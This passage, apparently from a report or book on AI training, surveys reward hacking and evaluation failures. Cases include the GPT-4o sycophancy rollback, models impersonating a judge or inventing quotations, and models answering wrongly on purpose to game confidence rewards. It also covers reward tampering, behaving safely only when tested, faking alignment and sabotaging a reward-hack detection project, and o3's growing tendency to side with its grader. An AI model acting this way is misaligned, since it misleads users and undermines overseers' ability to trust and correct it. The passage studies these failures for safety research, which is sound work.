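Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem in a more capable model at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times without an answer key, and the reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained commentary written as if by the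 judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A person reading the solutions would have noticed the impersonation, but might have missed a wrong answer concealed by a confidently stated shortcut.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a second role, a critic that earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when it could read the critic's objections. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely held, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded by an answer checker. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but when the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solutions it was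 criticising.

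## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

People may approve a wrong answer because they lack the time to check it, as the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues did. They may also approve an answer because it praises them or takes their side. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them when they are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

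OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday, April 28, the company began restoring an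 earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### The mechanism OpenAI proposed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

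As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.30 points higher than a flattering one. Adding the clicks shifts the scores by 0.20 towards the flattering answer, and a second change shifts them by another 0.15. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher and training starts to reinforce flattery, which tests of one change at a time would miss.

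OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It had initially blamed only an excessive focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. All of these accounts attribute the problem to user feedback, but neither of OpenAI's describes an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so how much the other changes contributed is unknown. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

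An experiment at Meta shows more directly how rewarding users' reactions can change a model's behavior. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, rewarding each for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. Only the weight on predicted Love reactions differed between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

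| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The responses became more cheerful, and the third version sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The team found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading responses. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

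Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so the 28% increase is roughly one extra heart per 3,600 messages. The small minority of users who click the heart can therefore change the responses everyone gets.

### When training increases agreement

The Meta model became too cheerful, which is not the same as agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases that kind of agreement. Their starting point is the KL-penalty formula, which reweights responses by exp(r/β). For a prompt that implies a false belief, let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Then

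change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_other) / M_all

Each M is the average of exp(r/β) over one group of the starting model's responses: those that agree, those that don't, or all of them. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training changes little. The danger is greatest when the model agrees in some responses and not in others.

The exponential also gives disproportionate weight to the highest scores, so a few highly rated flattering responses can outweigh honest responses that score better on average. Suppose half of the starting model's responses agree with the user. The honest responses all score 0.5, while 90% of the agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 1. Training with a strong KL penalty (β = 1) lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 42%, but training with a weak one (β = 0.1) raises it to 94%. A developer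 who checked for sycophancy only after gentle training could therefore wrongly conclude that a longer or more aggressive run would also reduce it.

In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found rewards that favoured agreement, but preference training does not always make sycophancy worse. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), reinforcement learning against the preference model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using the same preference model to pick the best of several responses reduced others. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a reward model that had little or no effect on flattering feedback about poems. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it depends on which responses users rewarded with their clicks, and outsiders cannot examine those clicks.

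### What each check showed

The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

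The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A model that praises a bad business plan doesn't help an attacker, so passing them revealed little about whether a model flattered its users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

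In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

The only doubts came from expert testers, some of whom told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The two published accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

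OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were the best evidence available, but one success doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Why the A/B test could not catch it

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also begun using the clicks as a training reward. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do so whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering, so OpenAI could not tell from a good result which had happened. Testing more users would have reduced the random error but would not have solved this problem.

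Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the score from the Love reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions during A/B tests. Han and colleagues at Meta rightly treat this as evidence that the reward model predicts users' reactions well. It also means that an A/B test that counts Love reactions will mostly repeat what the reward chart has already shown.

Measuring whether users come back does not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those it endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic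 responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so some of that gap may come from participants disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Participants also only said whether they would return, though the employees' account of HH suggests that real users do return to a chatbot that flatters them.

Many people may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a summary of the same research, notes that participants judged the sycophantic and critical chatbots equally objective. The models rarely told people outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

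Averages can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug abuse. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with the other 98%. It scored the same as before training on two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Real users may leave fainter clues, but an average over all users would still be a poor way to find such a problem.

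An A/B test can detect flattery if the developer measures it. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on live traffic, it checked a random sample of responses for sycophancy instead of relying on users' reactions. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the release, sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

### Why the public noticed

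Every quantitative check before the release missed the failure, but it was obvious to the public within two days of the rollout. During the A/B test of the same model, users saw only their own conversations, and OpenAI saw their reactions mainly as totals. After the release, people could show one another the worst responses, and some wrote absurd prompts to find out what ChatGPT would praise. People may recognize flattery more easily when it concerns a stranger's plan, such as a soggy cereal cafe, than when it concerns their own.

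The size of ChatGPT's audience also made the problem easier to notice. If one user in 10,000 complains, a test with 100,000 users produces 10 complaints, which a company could easily overlook. At the same rate, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce 50,000 complaints.

After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew only the most blatantly sycophantic version. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included the restored version, from late March. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

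Their investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Reporting of this kind cannot establish what caused each crisis. But HH was available for only a few days, so the milder sycophancy that lasted for months may well have done more damage.

### Sycophancy tests since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

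The first clear result came with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a set of prompts designed to resemble real conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and the system card doesn't say whether the same grader produced the test results. If it did, the evaluation was not fully held out. The card's section on sycophancy also doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release.

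*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the concern that training against a measure of sycophancy will eventually make the flattery subtler instead of removing it. Williams and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated booking assistant. The assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

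OpenAI's later tests have given more attention to users' wellbeing. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on new ChatGPT models, includes simulated multi-turn conversations. The August report has no section on sycophancy, and its emotional reliance scores can't replace one, because a model can flatter someone's business plan without encouraging them to depend on the model.

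The same report describes another release decision in which OpenAI gave evidence from real users more weight than a warning. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway because its experiments with real users had found no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The experiments provided better evidence than the company had in April 2025 because they measured the responses themselves rather than whether users liked them.

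By September 2026, OpenAI also had alignment tests that could block its staff from using a new model. The overview in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope, but doesn't mention flattery.

Independent tests suggest that other companies' models had the same problem. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Most of these models are now old, and newer scores are hard to compare because small choices in a test can change the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark that varies both the timing and the strength of a user's objection,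 making it hard to tell which caused a model to give in. It also cites research showing that models' scores change substantially when users phrase their view as a question instead of an assertion, and that test developers typically use AI judges without checking whether people would call the same responses sycophantic.

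## Goblins in ChatGPT and other faults that only counting shows

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often, usually in metaphors. It might call a software bug a "little goblin", for example. A reader who saw one such answer had no reason to object and might even have found it charming. OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that the habit grew over several models without showing up in any training chart or evaluation.

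After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. "Goblin" was probably still rare. If it had gone from 1 response in 10,000 to 2.75, for example, someone who read 100 responses would have had a 97% chance of not seeing the word.

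A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time, OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, whose system prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, an article about OpenAI's findings, mentions under Nerdy had risen by 3,881% since GPT-5.2, or roughly 40-fold. The playful prompt could explain some of the mentions, but their growth from model to model made OpenAI suspect its training.

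### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to check how reward signals had scored outputs from reinforcement learning. Codex compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher.

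Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others. Suppose fantasy stories average 0.8 and tax advice averages 0.5. The word "goblin" appears mostly in the stories, so comparing all outputs at once would make it seem to raise scores even if it had no effect. Algorithms such as GRPO also train on comparisons within a task.

If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, responses that mentioned them would have scored higher in about half of the datasets by chance. The actual share of 76.2% shows a clear tendency if the audit covered many datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many it covered or how much higher the scores were.

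The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the writing around it, since an output with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the output again would test this, but OpenAI does not describe such an experiment. OpenAI later also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, so the reward probably favoured creature metaphors in general. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

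### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce the answers in both cases, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

A simple calculation shows why the proportions might match. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding d to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about e^d. If d is 1.6, a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the Nerdy prompt becomes about 5 in 1,000, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 elsewhere becomes about 5 in 100,000. Both grow about fivefold, but a user would notice only the first increase. Real updates don't change the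 word's score equally under every prompt, so this is only a rough model of what happened.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as training examples. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive tic, such as "goblin".
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
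4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the tic even more readily.

Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model details unrelated to why a developer chose an example. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model cannot learn that the goblins were specific to the Nerdy personality.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". This fits the feedback loop, but OpenAI does not report a training run that removed only the examples or only the reward, so their separate effects are unknown.

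As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex's instructions to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction didn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it and see the goblins again.

### Traits without a marker word

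The word "goblin" is unusually easy to count because it is rare, it has few legitimate uses in most conversations, and a program can search for it. Even so, OpenAI included it in the first check only because one researcher had happened to notice it.

Suppose instead that the reward used to train an encouraging maths tutor slightly favours answers that leave out caveats. The model might then leave them out of medical and legal answers too. Each answer would read well, and many would be correct. To find the change, a developer would have to give the old and new models the same questions, decide which caveats each answer needed, and count the missing ones. The smaller the change, the more answers this would take. It would also be harder to remove the examples that teach the habit from the training data, because a text search can't find a missing caveat.

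Traits of this kind can transfer widely. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reinforcement learning to encourage beneficial traits, which made the model more truthful, more open to correction and more transparent. Even when the training covered only one domain, the model also improved on dozens of evaluations of other behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and health advice. It was also harder to push towards harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning. The researchers could see the transfer because they ran so many evaluations. They did not test whether harmful traits spread as widely or last as long, but a developer who tests only the training domain would not notice if they did.

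Habits of sentence structure are harder to count than mentions of goblins but easier than missing caveats. One such habit is denying a plain description and then offering a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint that found early signs that models overuse this device in some genres and underuse it in others. An average over all genres could therefore look normal.

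Fixing the habits people already know about may leave others in place. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a count by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do. It uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. But it says what something is *not* at 12 times the human rate. Developers may have suppressed the signs that critics were counting, though we can't tell from the figures alone.

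Only grammatical analysis reveals some drifts. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald compared the wording of AI models with paraphrases. The leading models overused several constructions that slow readers down, including nouns turned into verbs and clauses that omit "that", as in "the report the committee wrote". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations, and they differed between models. The researchers, quoted in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), attribute the problem to training for maths, code and reasoning, which they say favours dense text over text that people understand easily. That is plausible, but comparing finished text cannot identify which part of training is responsible.

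### Loss of variety

If a user asks for a random number between 1 and 10, 7 is a good answer. A model that always answers 7 is not choosing at random, but nobody can tell from one conversation. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online overview, argues that loss of variety persists partly for this reason. Post-training improves the typical answer, and the loss is visible only across many answers.

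Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For each prompt, they generated 16 outputs and estimated how many were effectively different. This estimate, called the Vendi score, ranges from 1 if all the outputs have the same meaning to 16 if they are all unrelated.

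On story prompts, the score fell from 6.9 for the pretrained model to about 2.6 for the two main post-trained versions, called Think and Instruct. Yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who compared stories one pair at a time would have seen only an improvement. Counting words would also have been misleading, because Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a separate scale even though its stories became more similar.

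The next table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety of meaning remained in later versions, as a percentage averaged over 15 tasks. RL-Zero is a group of versions trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
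| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most, although it uses no reward. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other AI models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this caused the large drop. Instruct's examples came from a broader mix, and it kept more variety at that stage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its stories were no better than the pretrained model's.

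Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer distinct wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety when it works as designed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that, with common settings, the ideal result of training puts most of its probability on a single kind of high-scoring output, because the KL-penalty formula weights each output by exp(r/β). Suppose a model opens half its stories with dialogue and half with description, and the reward model scores dialogue 0.3 higher. With a β of 0.1, dialogue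 becomes about 20 times (e³) as likely as description, so 95% of the stories open with it.

Equal rewards do not restore variety either. A model's correct solutions to a maths problem might use algebra nine times as often as a diagram. If a grading program gives both methods full marks, the ideal trained model keeps the same nine-to-one ratio, because the reward does not favour the rarer method.

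Developers can preserve some kinds of variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that standard supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more in larger models. Its alternative method uses annotations to anchor the meaning of the outputs. In a model with 2.5 billion weights, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between standard fine-tuning and the pretrained model, without lowering scores on standard tests.

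However, stories can score well for variety and still seem repetitive to readers. Stories about a lighthouse keeper, a chess player and a robot differ in vocabulary and subject, but all three might open with the weather and move from grief to hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) measured two such patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Both became less varied even with training methods meant to preserve diversity. Earlier work had judged those methods by wording and by numerical representations of meaning, measures that may not capture how a story is structured.

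The study's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the feedback. Raters may slightly prefer hopeful endings, for example, without wanting every story to have one. If so, this loss of variety is a form of reward hacking, and a developer would discover it only by thinking to count endings.

### Loss of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model answers 100 questions, each with 95% stated confidence, and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A single wrong answer doesn't prove this, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in 20 answers wrong at that confidence.

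An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 60% on half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 90% on the other half, of which 70% are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, although it is underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second. Researchers therefore group answers by stated confidence and check each group separately.

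Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Tan and colleagues, whose Gemma run collapsed once and then did not, mainly set out to find rewards that do. One of the most successful uses the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If c is the stated confidence, the model earns

- 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

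The table shows the average reward for a model that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Reward with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The Brier reward is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, a model that states it receives p² on average, so becoming more accurate also increases the reward.

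In the experiments, models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, the Brier reward produced a well-calibrated model with almost the same accuracy. The trend was mostly the same for other models and datasets, though all the models were small. Tan and colleagues also cite evidence that models can be overconfident before reinforcement learning, so a correctness reward may partly preserve existing overconfidence.

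A badly designed confidence reward can do more harm than overconfidence. If developers drop the 1 point for a correct answer and keep only the Brier penalties, an honest model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence loses nothing. If they keep the 1 point but double the penalties, an honest model with probability p of being right averages p(2p − 1) points. This is negative when p is below one half, so deliberately answering wrongly scores better only on hard questions.

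The 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. The table shows its accuracy on questions about a set of documents from which the researchers had removed two at random.

| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness with Brier penalties | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness with doubled penalties | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
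| Brier penalties only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With doubled penalties, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, models that exploited such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A calibration chart would not reveal this, because a model that reports zero confidence in answers that are always wrong is perfectly calibrated.

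The arithmetic does not predict when a model will learn the trick. With the same doubled penalties, accuracy hardly changed on BigMath but fell almost to zero on DeepMath, another set of maths problems. Even a reward that gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly also cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, from 53% to 33%.

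## Models that score well for the wrong reasons

Qwen 2.5 learned from confidence rewards to answer wrongly on purpose, and the problem was obvious because its accuracy fell to zero. A model can also exploit a faulty reward while doing its task as well as before. The problem then doesn't show in its scores, and most of its outputs look fine.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether language models find such exploits without being told to look. The researchers built four training environments, each with a different loophole.

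| Loophole | What a model can learn to do |
|---|---|
| Compliance that depends on context | Behave safely only in situations that look like tests |
| Proxy metric | Copy text to raise an automatic score |
| Reward tampering | Change a score field that the environment leaves exposed |
| Self-evaluation | Overstate the correctness of its own answers |

The models often learned the exploit, and in some cases their ordinary task scores held steady or improved as it became more common. To see how both can happen, suppose a model's reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus its own rating of each answer, from 0 to 1. During training, its accuracy rises from 60% to 65% and its average self-rating from 0.6 to 1. Its average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.65, but almost nine-tenths of that gain comes from the higher self-ratings.

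The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. They also spread from a capable model to others through supervised fine-tuning, which is probably how goblins passed between OpenAI's models. Fine-tuning only on the first model's high-scoring outputs might not prevent this, since an exploit can leave the task score unchanged. In several cases, the exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it through fine-tuning.

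The researchers planted the loopholes themselves, so the results don't show how common such loopholes are in commercial training. The limited transfer also counts against the most alarming interpretation, that learning one cheat makes a model untrustworthy in general, although an earlier study at Anthropic found something much closer to that.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew could be exploited. One cheat ended the test program early with the code that signals success, so the grader recorded a pass even though the tests had not run.

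The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while pursuing something else. In another test, the model worked as a coding agent on a project to detect reward hacking and tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

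One explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining data to associate cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding the cheating also strengthened the rest. The researchers tested this by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The cheats and the rewards were the same, so the difference must have come from how the model interpreted the cheating.

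Anthropic then gave a misaligned model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the safety training had worked. More varied safety training was more effective, and so was preventing the cheating.

The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked vulnerable environments, so the rates are not estimates for a normal training run. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that it ran two of the same tests on checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 and found no misconduct of this kind. Successful cheating had been very rare in o3's training run, so the two results don't conflict.

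### Reward-seeking

o3 also increasingly reasoned about how a task would be graded or who might be watching. During one stage of training that included no alignment tasks, the share of its responses to alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of the tests, the model reasoned about oversight more often while the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

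Reward-seeking means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Thinking about the grader is not harmful in itself, since a model could consider what the grader rewards and still do what the user asked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked o3 for an odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and o3 answered 4.

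Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may learn to skip difficult unit tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader, and so hack the reward without seeking it. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Training cannot correct such a model, because the model earns the same reward as one that wants to do what its developers intend. The two models would behave differently only where the grader is wrong or absent.

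### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal reward-seeking, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organization) and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs and measured whether the behaviour changed too.

They started with choices that have no right answer. A Python programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter form called a list comprehension, and the choice is a matter of style. The procedure has three steps:

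1. Train one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards list comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count the list comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

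R is the share of outputs with feature f, which here is a list comprehension. If the first copy uses one in 80% of its outputs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap like this means the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and a negative gap means the reverse.

The team could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized that it was being tested. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI model acting on those wants, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

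The experiment includes the users' opposing preference because an earlier version, in which the documents described only one party's wishes, failed. One model in that version had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required list comprehensions, it started using them because it concluded that the leadership must support EU law. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not identify whom the model was trying to please.

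For most comparisons, the team converted the rates to log-odds, log[R / (1 − R)], before subtracting. A rate that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 percentage points however strong the effect, and log-odds correct for this.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before any safety training. They tested three style features and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation against one another in pairs. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

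On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the early ones did, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between other parties changed little. Getting better at absorbing documents would have widened those gaps too, so it cannot by itself explain the shift toward the grader.

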